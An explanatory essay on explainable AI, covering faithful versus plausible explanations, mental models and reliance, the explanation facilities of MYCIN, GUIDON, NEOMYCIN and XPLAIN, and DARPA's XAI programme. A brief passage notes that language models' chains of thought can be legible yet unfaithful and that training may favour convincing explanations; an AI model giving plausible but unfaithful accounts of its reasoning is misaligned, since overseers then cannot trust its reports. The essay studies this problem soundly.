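# Explainable AI and human-agent interaction: why systems must justify their outputs in terms humans can follow

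## What it means for a person to follow an AI system's explanation

Explainable AI is a branch of research that tries to make AI systems give reasons for their outputs that the people using them can follow. A doctor may want to know why a program rates one patient as high-risk, and a loan applicant why a lender's software turned them down. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) give the usual questions: "How does it work?", "What mistakes can it make?" and "Why did it just do that?" Whoever answers has to leave something out and assume that the listener already knows certain things. The listener fills the gaps, so someone can accept an explanation and still misunderstand the system because they filled them wrongly.

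### Why a model's parameters are not reasons

Early AI programs mostly followed rules that people had written. Most AI systems today contain a learned model, which is a mathematical formula whose numbers, called parameters, are set by a training procedure. The designers choose the form of the formula and collect examples, such as past borrowers and whether they repaid. The procedure then adjusts the parameters until the formula's outputs closely fit the examples.

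A small learned model can be fairly easy to read. Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that FICO, whose credit scores many American lenders use, trains its models by logistic regression. This method multiplies each input, such as the number of late payments, by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. A neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots, combines millions or billions of weighted sums. No person picked the weights, and few of them mean anything on their own.

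Even a weight that looks readable can mislead. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or a weak immune system. If frail people get vaccinated more often, a model without those inputs will link vaccination to higher risk. The weight correctly describes the formula, but anyone who concluded from it that vaccination causes flu would be wrong. Training adjusts each parameter to reduce error in combination with all the others, and nothing in the process makes it match an idea a person might have.

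One approach is to build an interpretable model, with a form simple enough that a person can follow its calculation directly. The alternative is to train an opaque model and then add a post-hoc explanation, such as a list of the inputs that counted most or a sentence in English. Lipton points out, however, that despite their simple form, a linear formula with enough inputs or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

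### Explanation, justification and faithfulness

An explanation is the information a system gives a person about why it produced an output. A justification is the grounds that make the output, or the rule behind it, correct, and the system may not contain those grounds. Lipton describes a case where the two differ. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. The data supported this, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. "Low risk, because the patient has asthma" would have explained the output accurately, but using it to justify giving such a patient lower priority would have been disastrous, because the risk was low only as long as doctors treated these patients more aggressively.

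The same gap exists in counterfactual explanations, a popular type that names a small change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) states that these explanations describe only what the system "believes", which need not match reality. American credit rules allow this gap, giving applicants a right to an explanation even if the justification stays obscure. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, requires a lender to give its actual reasons for a refusal, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see what the car has to do with creditworthiness.

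Whether an explanation is accurate is separate from whether people believe it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it reports what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces people. Both terms are now standard. They consider a judge who sees a forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing account of how the model arrived at it. If the account is unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no account at all.

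People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted words would signal a correct answer. Yet the highlights would contain no information about how the system worked. Users' approval and improved results therefore cannot establish faithfulness, and a test has to involve the model itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites one such test, in which researchers scramble the model's parameters. If the method still returns the same explanation, that explanation does not describe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation simpler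 than the process it describes loses some information.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output ("why did it refuse me?"), and a global one covers the system's overall behaviour ("whom does it refuse?"). According to *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), people given a counterfactual as a local explanation tend to extend it to cases they have not seen, some possibly unrelated.

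### Mental models, reliance and the feeling of understanding

The listener uses explanations to build a mental model, a personal picture of how the system works, and uses that model to predict what the system will do. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that good explanations improve the user's mental model, and that a better mental model leads to better performance and to trust that fits the system's real abilities. They don't take this for granted, because people have run a simulated industrial plant well with limited or even incorrect ideas of how it worked. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can instead give users faulty mental models, and through them trust that the system has not earned.

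Researchers can test a person's mental model of a system by asking the person to predict its outputs. Simulatability is how well the person can do this after seeing the system's explanations, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses the word in roughly this way. Lipton had used it more strictly, for a model so simple that a person could take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Few useful models meet Lipton's definition. The prediction test is less demanding, and researchers can apply it to any system.

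Another test is whether people rely on a system's advice appropriately, which means accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting right advice is called underreliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish all of these from trust, which is an attitude. For example, an employee may have to use a program they distrust. A user who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will be right most of the time without ever having told good advice from bad. In their review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis found three competing views on how to define appropriate reliance, which makes results hard to compare across studies.

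None of these measures records whether the user feels informed, for good reason. The philosopher J. D. Trout, in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), argues that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, although it does lead people to accept one. He attributes the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the best-known experiments on the subject, by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, including zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these worked and later rated themselves again, and their ratings fell. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, which suggests that users may not notice by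 themselves when they have not understood a machine. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, predict that the problem will grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get.

Satisfaction questionnaires have the same weakness. The scale that Hoffman and colleagues designed for XAI measures, by their own definition, how well users feel they understand. It can show that users were satisfied with an explanation, but researchers have to ask users for a prediction to learn whether they can now foresee what the system will do.

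### What an explanation can leave out

Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that every causal explanation is incomplete, so incompleteness alone does not make understanding an illusion. The word "illusion" fits people who do not realise how limited the scope of their explanation is. In ordinary conversation, speakers can safely leave out what belongs to their common ground, meaning what both sides know and know that they share. Logicians call an argument that leaves a premise or conclusion for the hearer to supply an enthymeme, and misunderstanding arises when the hearer supplies the wrong one.

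A small invented lender shows how. It takes an applicant's income in thousands of dollars, subtracts 10 for each missed payment, and approves anyone who scores 20 or more:

score = income − 10 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 35 and two missed payments scores 35 − 20 = 15. The lender writes, "refused because of two missed payments". This explanation is faithful as far as it goes, because the missed payments lowered the score and the applicant would have passed with one fewer.

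The lender has still left out an inference, the subtraction that gives 15 and the comparison of 15 with 20. It has also left out the premises needed for that arithmetic: applicants lose 10 points per missed payment, and the pass mark is 20. Each of these gaps is an omitted step, meaning any inference, premise or definition that an explanation needs but does not state.

An explanation can also leave out what a concept means. It might cite a missed payment, for example, without saying whether a payment that arrives a day late counts as missed. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of an expert's three-sentence account of how cruise control works, which mentions a magnet on the drive shaft and an accelerator linkage. A reader might fairly object that it leaves some concepts unexplained.

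The order of the steps also matters. The lender may look at missed payments first and stop there, or it may add everything up before deciding, and these are different rules. An inference trace, which records a program's steps in order, would show which rule the lender used, but not why the steps came in that order. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) report in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* that this was a major problem with the traces of the earliest expert systems, which showed the rules that had led to a decision but not the system's goals or strategy.

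Finally, the lender's letter mentions the missed payments but leaves out another cause, low income. If the applicant's income had been 40, the same two missed payments would have given a score of exactly 20, and the lender would have approved the application. Low income contributed as much to the refusal as the payments did. Heck, following the philosopher J. L. Mackie, describes a cause as one necessary part of a larger condition that is enough to bring about the result. Here, two missed payments are enough for refusal only when income is below 40.

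Suppose the reader of the letter supplies the premise "any missed payment disqualifies". This premise fits both the letter's wording and the reader's own case, so the matter seems settled and the reader feels informed.

| Income (thousands) | Missed payments | Score | Lender's decision | What the reader's premise predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 2 | 15 | refuse | refuse |
| 35 | 1 | 25 | approve | refuse |
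| 50 | 2 | 30 | approve | refuse |
| 15 | 0 | 15 | refuse | no ground for refusal |

The premise works for the case the lender explained but fails for the other three. It could also harm the reader, because someone who believes they need a clean record has no reason to reapply after a pay rise of 5,000, even though that would have been enough.

Real refusal letters leave the same room for error. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", and may write "length of residence" to mean that the residence was too short. The commentary distinguishes factors that feed into a score from factors that trigger automatic denial, but the lender only has to name the factor in either case, so an applicant who reads "missed payments" may not be able to tell which rule applied. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions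 Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, compare such letters with counterfactuals such as "$5,000 more income would have brought approval", which at least give the size and direction of the change. But counterfactuals also depend on unstated assumptions. An applicant who changes jobs to earn more may lose credit for length of employment, if the model also counts it, and the lender may have changed the model by the time the applicant reapplies.

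There is evidence that people read too much into accurate explanations. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed four types of explanation to 200 crowd workers in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The explanations were for models that predict the risk of chronic disease, and these models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was faithful. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and another that it left open, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One explanation was a bar chart of how much each medical measurement mattered to the model overall. It did not show the direction of each effect, so nobody could tell from it whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk.

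On statements that the explanations settled, between 50% and 85% of participants answered correctly, depending on the type of explanation. On statements the explanations left open, the highest figure was 39%, for counterfactuals, and guessing would have produced about 33%. Participants who read too much into the bar chart were more confident than those who saw its limits. The same was true when the explanation was the model's own structure, but there was no significant difference in confidence for the other two types. Each type came with its own questions, so differences in wording may partly explain how the types ranked. With all four types, participants were better at understanding what the explanation told them than at noticing what it left out.

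Researchers first met the problem in the medical expert systems of the 1970s, such as MYCIN, which could display the rules it had used. DARPA, the US military's research agency, returned to the problem for learned models in a programme from 2017 to 2021. Language models have changed the problem because they can write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before an answer. The legibility of this reasoning, meaning how easily a person can follow and check it, does not prove that it is faithful, or true to the model. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models favours convincing explanations over faithful ones.

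## Expert systems and the steps their rules left out, 1972–1993

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and the drugs to treat them. It was one of the first expert systems, programs that store specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. People wrote every rule in medical vocabulary, so MYCIN had none of the unreadable parameters of a learned model. Its developers could reasonably hope that doctors would understand its advice if they saw the rules behind it.

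The first explanation feature was a tool for finding programming errors. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realised that an English translation of the rule would give doctors a partial justification for the program's questions. In 1973 Gorry, who worked on a similar program at MIT, argued that such systems had to explain their actions in terms a physician could understand. Randall Davis then replaced RULE with two commands, WHY and HOW, which let users explore the whole chain of reasoning.

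### How WHY and HOW replayed the rules

A MYCIN rule had conditions, a conclusion and a certainty factor, which was a number showing how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion. For example, if a bacterium was round and gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), MYCIN concluded with a certainty of 0.8 that it was a *Neisseria*.

The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It found the rules whose conclusions concerned that goal and checked their conditions. Any condition it could not yet confirm became a new goal, which it pursued in the same way. When no rule could settle a goal, the program asked the doctor.

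MYCIN recorded this search in a tree-shaped inference trace, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node held a goal, the rules MYCIN had tried and, for any rule that failed, the condition that made it fail. The WHY command moved up the tree, from a question to the rule that needed the answer and the goal that rule served. The HOW command moved down the tree, to the grounds for a conclusion MYCIN had already reached.

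In a sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, it replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category, and it lists the conditions of the rule that it has already confirmed. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN replies that the category will help to identify the organism. The doctor can then type HOW to see how MYCIN confirmed any of these conditions. It confirmed one by applying another rule, and a second from the doctor's own answer to question 11.

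After a consultation, doctors could also ask why MYCIN had not reached a particular conclusion. In one example, it had ruled out streptococcus because the only relevant rule required a round organism and this one was rod-shaped.

All these answers were faithful to the rules. The developers had built the rules from about 60 standard components, each with an English template. The program translated a rule when it displayed it, so nobody had to write a separate explanation that might later no longer match the program.

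### The steroids consultation

William Clancey, then a doctoral student on the project, examined what this replay left out. One of the main examples in his report, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), is a consultation about a patient called J. Smith, who has bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The laboratory has not identified the organism. MYCIN asks whether Smith is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times, and the program displays three rules:

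- If Smith is not a compromised host, Smith is definitely not immunosuppressed (rule 343).
- If Smith is not immunosuppressed, Smith has definitely not received corticosteroids, a class of steroid drugs (rule 395).
- If a patient with bacterial meningitis is receiving corticosteroids, the organism may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1) (rule 543).

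The doctor answers that Smith is not a compromised host. From this, MYCIN infers that Smith has not received steroids, so rule 543 no longer applies. When the doctor later asks how the program knew about the steroids, it cites rule 395 and question 23, the one about the compromised host.

The doctor never mentioned steroids. A doctor who did not think of steroid treatment as weakening a patient's defences could have answered question 23 wrongly without noticing, and the replay would show where the mistake occurred.

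The trace does not show why steroid use is evidence of *E. coli*. Steroids weaken the immune response, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an infection. Rule 543 links steroids directly to *E. coli* without these intermediate steps. MYCIN contained so little of the surrounding medical knowledge that, as Clancey notes, its rules never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

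The order of the steps was another problem. MYCIN established that Smith had meningitis before establishing that it was bacterial, because whoever wrote the rule had listed the conditions from general to specific. It considered alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was number 543. A user who saw both sequences in a trace could not tell which reflected medical judgement.

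The alcoholism rule required the patient to be over 17 so that the program would not ask whether a child was an alcoholic. A reader might mistake this condition for a fact about which bacteria infect adults.

### GUIDON and the tetracycline rule

These gaps became obvious when Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He had expected the experts' rules to make good teaching material and the existing explanations to do much of the teaching. He found it "completely surprising" how little the explanations could help a student. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* points out that a practising doctor might already know most of the rules and need only a reminder, but a student lacked that shared knowledge.

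Clancey had been in the student's position himself. He joined the project in January 1975 and, as he recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), wrote an essay that April about why one short rule was so hard to understand. The rule was that MYCIN should not prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children below a certain age. He understood every word but could not see why the rule was correct.

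In the 1982 report the age limit is 8, and Clancey supplies the missing chain:

tetracycline in a young child
→ chelation of the drug in growing bones
→ discoloured teeth
→ an undesirable change to the body
→ do not prescribe tetracycline

Chelation here means that the drug is deposited in developing bone. The child's permanent teeth turn black, and the harm the rule is meant to prevent is mainly social. MYCIN could faithfully report that it had rejected tetracycline because the patient was 6, but it contained none of this justification.

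Adding the three intermediate steps makes the rule much clearer, but it also creates new gaps, and the explanation has no natural end. The chain does not explain how the drug gets from bones to teeth, under what conditions chelation occurs, or which molecules and ions take part. Each link could be expanded into another chain, and Clancey remarks that the explanation soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. The other end of the chain could also be extended, because it relies on the unstated assumption that people do not want black teeth.

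Most readers nevertheless feel satisfied once they hear about the teeth. According to Clancey, an explanation satisfies people when it connects to a pattern they already know. People know that drugs can have unwanted effects, such as nausea or diarrhoea, and that doctors avoid drugs for this reason. Discoloured teeth fit this pattern, so the listener can supply the rest. How far an explanation needs to go therefore depends on what the listener already knows.

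How much justification a rule needs also depends on what the listener wants to do. Someone who only has to follow the rule needs none. A doctor whose young patient has a life-threatening infection, with no better drug available, needs to know that the rule protects the child's teeth, not the child's life. Clancey writes, "You can deliberately break the rule because you understand it." The chemistry of chelation would not help this doctor, although it might help someone design a safer drug.

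An explanation may not have to be true to help a student remember a rule. Teachers had long told medical students that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research had discredited this explanation, but Clancey still considered it a useful memory aid. A student could apply the rule correctly while being wrong about why it worked, and a test on ordinary cases would not reveal the error.

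### What it takes to justify a rule

Not every rule needs a long chain behind it. Clancey found four kinds of justification in MYCIN:

| Kind of justification | Example of a rule | What makes the rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A gram-negative, rod-shaped organism that grows without oxygen may be *Bacteroides* | The properties of a class of organisms |
| Causal | A patient on steroids may have meningitis from *E. coli* | A process in the body |
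| World fact | A male patient is not pregnant | Common knowledge |
| Definition | A drug that was taken by mouth and poorly absorbed was not adequately administered | The meaning of "adequately administered" |

When a rule is based on a property, a definition or a fact about the world, telling the user so is usually enough explanation. Causal rules are harder to explain because they depend on an underlying process. Medical researchers sometimes have a detailed model of that process and sometimes know only that two things occur together. MYCIN represented all four kinds of rule the same way, so it could not identify which ones needed more explanation.

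A justification covers only part of what a rule's author knew. Clancey divided the knowledge left out of the rules into support, strategy and structure. Support is the justification itself, such as the effect of steroids on the immune system. Strategy is the plan for deciding what to consider next, which in the steroids case means looking for facts that would widen the list of possible diagnoses. Structure is the set of categories, such as "risk factors for a compromised host" and "unusual causes of meningitis", that connects a general strategy to particular medical facts.

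Categories also help to justify rules. One MYCIN rule went directly from a very low white blood cell count to three possible bacteria. Clancey explains the link through more general categories. The low count is a form of immunosuppression, which makes the patient a compromised host, and a compromised host can fall ill from organisms that normally live in the body, including these three. The listener learns no molecular biology but can see that the steroids rule and the white-cell rule follow the same pattern.

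Clancey wrote a program that produced explanations of this sort for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. The program described each rule as evidence for a stage of infection, from an organism's entry into the body to the first symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. But it left out that the bacterium in question normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that it travels through the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain, so only readers with enough medical knowledge to supply these steps could follow the explanation.

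### Whether the experts had left steps out

Experts did not always know the full chain of reasoning behind the rules they gave the computer. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often could not. Others gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Some of the causal models behind the rules may have been incomplete, and some experts may never have learned them.

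Experts can work this way because the intermediate steps rarely change. Tetracycline affects growing bones in much the same way from one child to another, so neither a doctor nor a program has reason to work through the chemistry for each patient. MYCIN could therefore choose drugs well without this knowledge, and formal evaluations of its advice had been favourable. But its good performance was no evidence that the program, or even the people who wrote it, could explain why the rules were correct.

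The missing knowledge matters most when circumstances change. Clancey describes an outbreak of a fungal form of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught the disease by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but this time unusual winds had carried the organisms to the Bay Area. Someone who knew only that the disease was linked to travel would have been baffled, while an expert who understood how the infection reached people could see that the mechanism had not changed.

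One remedy was to rewrite the rules to include every causal step. Clancey argued against this because doctors often cannot confirm those steps directly. For example, they may infer how an organism entered the body only after making the diagnosis. Someone who always reasoned from the full causal model would also be slow at ordinary cases. He concluded that a system needed the short rules for solving problems and a partly redundant causal model for explaining them. The drawback is that the explanation then describes why a rule is correct rather than how the program reached its answer, so users need to know which they are getting.

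Strategy was easier to add. Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which kept its strategy in general rules such as "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." Labels in a hierarchy of diseases marked which causes of bacterial meningitis were unusual. NEOMYCIN could then explain why it asked a question by referring to its plan, whereas MYCIN could cite only the next rule in the chain. The work took many hours of interviews with the people who originally wrote the rules, because nobody had recorded their reasons for writing them that way. NEOMYCIN still had no support knowledge, and neither did any of the other expert systems Clancey compared with it.

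Clancey at first regarded a justification as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993 he preferred to call it a design rationale, meaning a record of what was wrong with an earlier version of the model, given how people had used it, and why the developers had changed it. On this view, the reasons for a rule can change with its users' goals and circumstances.

The tetracycline rule shows why this idea is attractive. In his 1993 recollection the age limit is 7, not 8, and the causal chain from chelation to discoloured teeth gives no reason to prefer either number. To assess the limit, a reader would need to know who chose it, for which patients, and what went wrong with any alternative. But a design rationale does not replace the causal account, because a doctor deciding whether to break the rule needs to know whether the drug does in fact discolour children's teeth.

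### Choosing steps for a particular user

If the right stopping point depends on the listener, a program needs some information about the listener. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* describes a prototype that Jerold Wallis and Shortliffe built for this purpose. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. The builders scored every concept separately for complexity and importance, because simple ideas can be essential and complicated ones dispensable.

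The program mentioned a concept if its complexity lay between the user's expertise and a limit two points higher. It treated concepts below that range as too obvious and those above it as too detailed. If the user asked for more detail, the program raised the upper limit by another two points. It also included any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's expertise, and it always kept the two ends of the chain. When it skipped a step, it joined the concepts on either side with a broader statement.

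The main example explains how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones:

| Concept, from cause to effect | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | shown | shown | shown |
| More cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | omitted | omitted | omitted |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | omitted | omitted | shown |
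| More bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | omitted | shown | shown |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | shown | shown | shown |
| High calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | omitted | shown | shown |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | omitted | omitted | omitted |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | shown | shown | shown |

A user at level 3 learns that the glands raise blood calcium, which causes the stones. At level 6, the range runs from 6 to 8. High blood calcium is too simple to fall within it, but its importance of 8 is just enough to keep it in the explanation.

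At level 7 it would no longer be enough, because by the same arithmetic the answer would go from osteoclasts straight to calcium in the urine. That would leave out both bone breakdown and high blood calcium, the central idea of the explanation. A real specialist could easily supply the missing steps, but a user who had chosen too high a number would see no sign that anything was missing. This is a serious risk because people overestimate how well they understand mechanisms.

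The sample answers also omit the certainty factors. The link from high urinary calcium to stones has a certainty of only 0.5, but the program prints that one causes the other. Its answers are better when it reasons from an effect back to a possible cause. When asked why bilirubin in the fluid around a fetus suggests that the fetus's blood cells are breaking down, it describes the mechanism and adds that the inference is uncertain because the mother's blood might have entered the fluid.

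Wallis and Shortliffe presented these dialogues as demonstrations of a prototype and reported no test on users. The program had no English interface, and its builders set all the scores by hand. They hoped that later systems would derive the scores from the content of the network. From 2007 onwards, other researchers developed formal methods for choosing which steps to state.

Doctors using MYCIN could add a number to the WHY command to get a summary of several rules at once, but they seldom did. Wallis and Shortliffe took this as a reason for the program to choose the level of detail. Few developers followed their lead, at least at first. Kass and Finin (1988), in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, wrote that most expert systems still neglected to tailor explanations to the user.

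### Keeping the reasons a program was built on

William Swartout instead sought to capture the missing justifications while a program was being built. He worked with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program lowered the dose for patients whose condition made them more sensitive to the drug.

The old version of the advisor explained itself by translating its code into English. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), Swartout shows how confusing the result could be. To explain how it had adjusted for a thyroid disorder, the program listed the items it had added to and removed from internal lists. It also reported setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, but never stated plainly that it would lower the dose. The account was faithful to the code, but much of it described bookkeeping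 that no doctor would care about.

In the spring of 1979 Swartout asked medical students and fellows to try the old advisor and ask him any questions aloud. Some asked how the program had calculated a figure, which it could explain. Others wanted a justification, such as why it had recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to explain that himself, telling them that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. A third group of questions was about what words meant. One user did not know whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but unchanging.

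The program could not justify the reduction because the programmer had needed the reason only while writing the code. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His solution, XPLAIN, wrote the advisor's code itself and recorded how it had done so.

XPLAIN started with two stores of knowledge. The domain model contained medical facts, mostly about what causes what. For example, low potassium in the blood makes it easier for parts of the heart other than its normal pacemaker to set the rhythm, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. Too much digitalis has the same effect, and so does high calcium. The domain principles were general methods for reaching a goal. One principle for handling drug toxicity was to check the patient for any finding that can cause the same danger as too much of the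 drug, and to give less of the drug if that finding is present.

An automatic programmer, which Swartout calls the writer, began with the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals. When it reached the goal of anticipating toxicity, it compared the principle with the domain model and found two matches, low potassium and high calcium. It then wrote a check for each. It continued until every goal was a basic operation, and it saved the whole tree of goals along with the principles it had applied.

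When a user asked why the new advisor needed the potassium level, XPLAIN looked up the part of the tree that had produced the question. It explained that it was anticipating toxicity, described how both low potassium and digitalis could lead to fibrillation, and said it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the user asked the same about calcium, it gave a shorter answer that noted the similarity to potassium. The principles also marked which steps were only record-keeping, so XPLAIN could leave them out of its explanations.

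This was an advance on handwritten explanations stored next to the code, because those can go out of date when someone changes the program. XPLAIN generated both the program and its explanations from the same facts and principles, so a justification gave the actual reason for a step. Any medical error in the domain model would still appear in both the advice and its justification.

XPLAIN also did not solve the problem of where an explanation should stop. It could explain why it checked for low potassium but not why low potassium affects the heart's rhythm, because its model contained the causal link but not the mechanism behind it. The sample answers also omit how low the potassium must be and how much the dose will fall, so a doctor who accepted one would know the purpose of the check but could not predict the recommended dose.

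Swartout (1983) reports that XPLAIN rebuilt major parts of the advisor and gave better explanations. His main evidence was a comparison of the old and new programs' output. The differences are easy to see, but the 1979 trials used the old advisor, so they showed that users wanted justifications, not that XPLAIN's helped anyone understand or predict the program.

### Answering follow-up questions

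XPLAIN did not handle questions about what words meant, and a user who failed to follow its answer had little to fall back on. MYCIN had the same weakness. It treated each question in isolation, so users had to spell out what they were asking about every time. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that the MYCIN team found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before. When a doctor typed WHY at the question about the compromised host, MYCIN always explained what the answer was for, even if the doctor wanted to know how weakened defences relate to meningitis or what the term means.

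In *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, Johanna Moore and Swartout (1989) tried to solve this by having the program keep a record of its own explanations. The program plans each answer from a set of explanation strategies and records what the answer was meant to achieve, how it tried to achieve it, and what it assumed. When the user asks a follow-up question or does not understand, the program uses this record to work out what the question refers to and to clarify its answer. The new system stored the reasons for each part of an explanation, as XPLAIN had done for each step of the advisor.

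Follow-up questions are hard for a computer to interpret because a single question often refers to both the subject and the earlier explanation. In *Pointing*, a paper from 1990, Moore and Swartout avoided much of the difficulty by letting users point to the part of the text they wanted clarified. The program could respond because it had a record of why that part was there. The method still relied on users to notice what they had not understood, so someone who had filled a gap with the wrong premise without noticing would have no reason to point.

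Evidence about users was thin throughout this period. Moore and Swartout illustrated the 1989 system with example dialogues, which show that it could respond to a follow-up question but not how often real users understood correctly in the end. The most substantial figure in the MYCIN team's history comes from a survey of 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a computer consultant. The survey is strong evidence that physicians wanted explanations, but it does not show that explanations improved their decisions. DARPA later looked back on this work with learned models in mind.

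The team also wanted explanations for several purposes that can conflict, including finding errors, teaching users and persuading them to accept advice. An explanation may persuade a doctor without helping the doctor to spot a mistake. In 1993 Clancey criticised the early work for treating explanation as a transfer of knowledge from an all-knowing program to an ignorant user, when it was closer to a negotiation. He wrote that if he could start again, he would give MYCIN to medical students before building GUIDON. He would show them cases that it handled well, then challenge them to find new cases in the clinic that it would get wrong and to explain why it had failed.

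## DARPA's case for explainable AI, 2015–2017

By the mid-2010s, the most successful AI programs no longer contained rules that a WHY command could display. DARPA expected military analysts and operators to depend on learned models, and it wanted them to have explanations of the models' outputs. The agency formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). It made its case for the programme in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals dated 10 August.

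### The argument of the call

In outline, the argument has four premises:

- Learned models outperform the rule-based systems that came before them.
- Learned models are opaque.
- The people who use a model have to decide when to act on its outputs.
- Without reasons, they will trust it wrongly or not use it at all.

DARPA concluded that users would need explanations to understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them well.

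DARPA's case starts with a short history of the field. Early AI systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, so a trace of their inferences could form the basis of an explanation. But these systems cost too much to build and handled real-world complexity poorly. Neural networks and other learned models did better by forming their own internal representations, which are much harder to read. DARPA therefore described the lack of explanations as partly a result of AI's success.

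The early traces were less useful than this history suggests. Clancey had found that MYCIN could display every rule it used but did not contain the reasons behind those rules. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) later conceded that early explanations had not met users' needs, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not enough. A learned model that displayed its workings as clearly as MYCIN did would still not give users the reasons behind them.

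For the third premise, DARPA described two users. One is an intelligence analyst whose software picks out items of interest from huge collections of video, images and other data. The analyst must reject false alarms, notice when the model's performance drifts, and decide which items to investigate or report as evidence. The other is an operator who tests an autonomous system, such as a drone, and decides how to use it on future missions. The analyst mainly needs to know why the software flagged a particular item, while the operator needs to understand how the system behaves overall.

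Gunning (2016), the programme's manager, told prospective bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that users should be able to find out why a system did something, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct its errors. His slides also list what users of an explainable system would be able to say, such as "I understand why" and "I know when you fail". In that list, the more modest "I know why you erred" replaces correcting errors. DARPA warned in its call that letting users correct mistakes might be beyond most existing techniques.

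DARPA gave little argument for the fourth premise, but Army researchers later described how it might come true. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, point out that people rely more on an automated system the better it performs, even in cases where it is wrong. More sophisticated learning methods also tend to be more opaque. Users may trust a system too much because it is usually right, or too little because they cannot see how it works.

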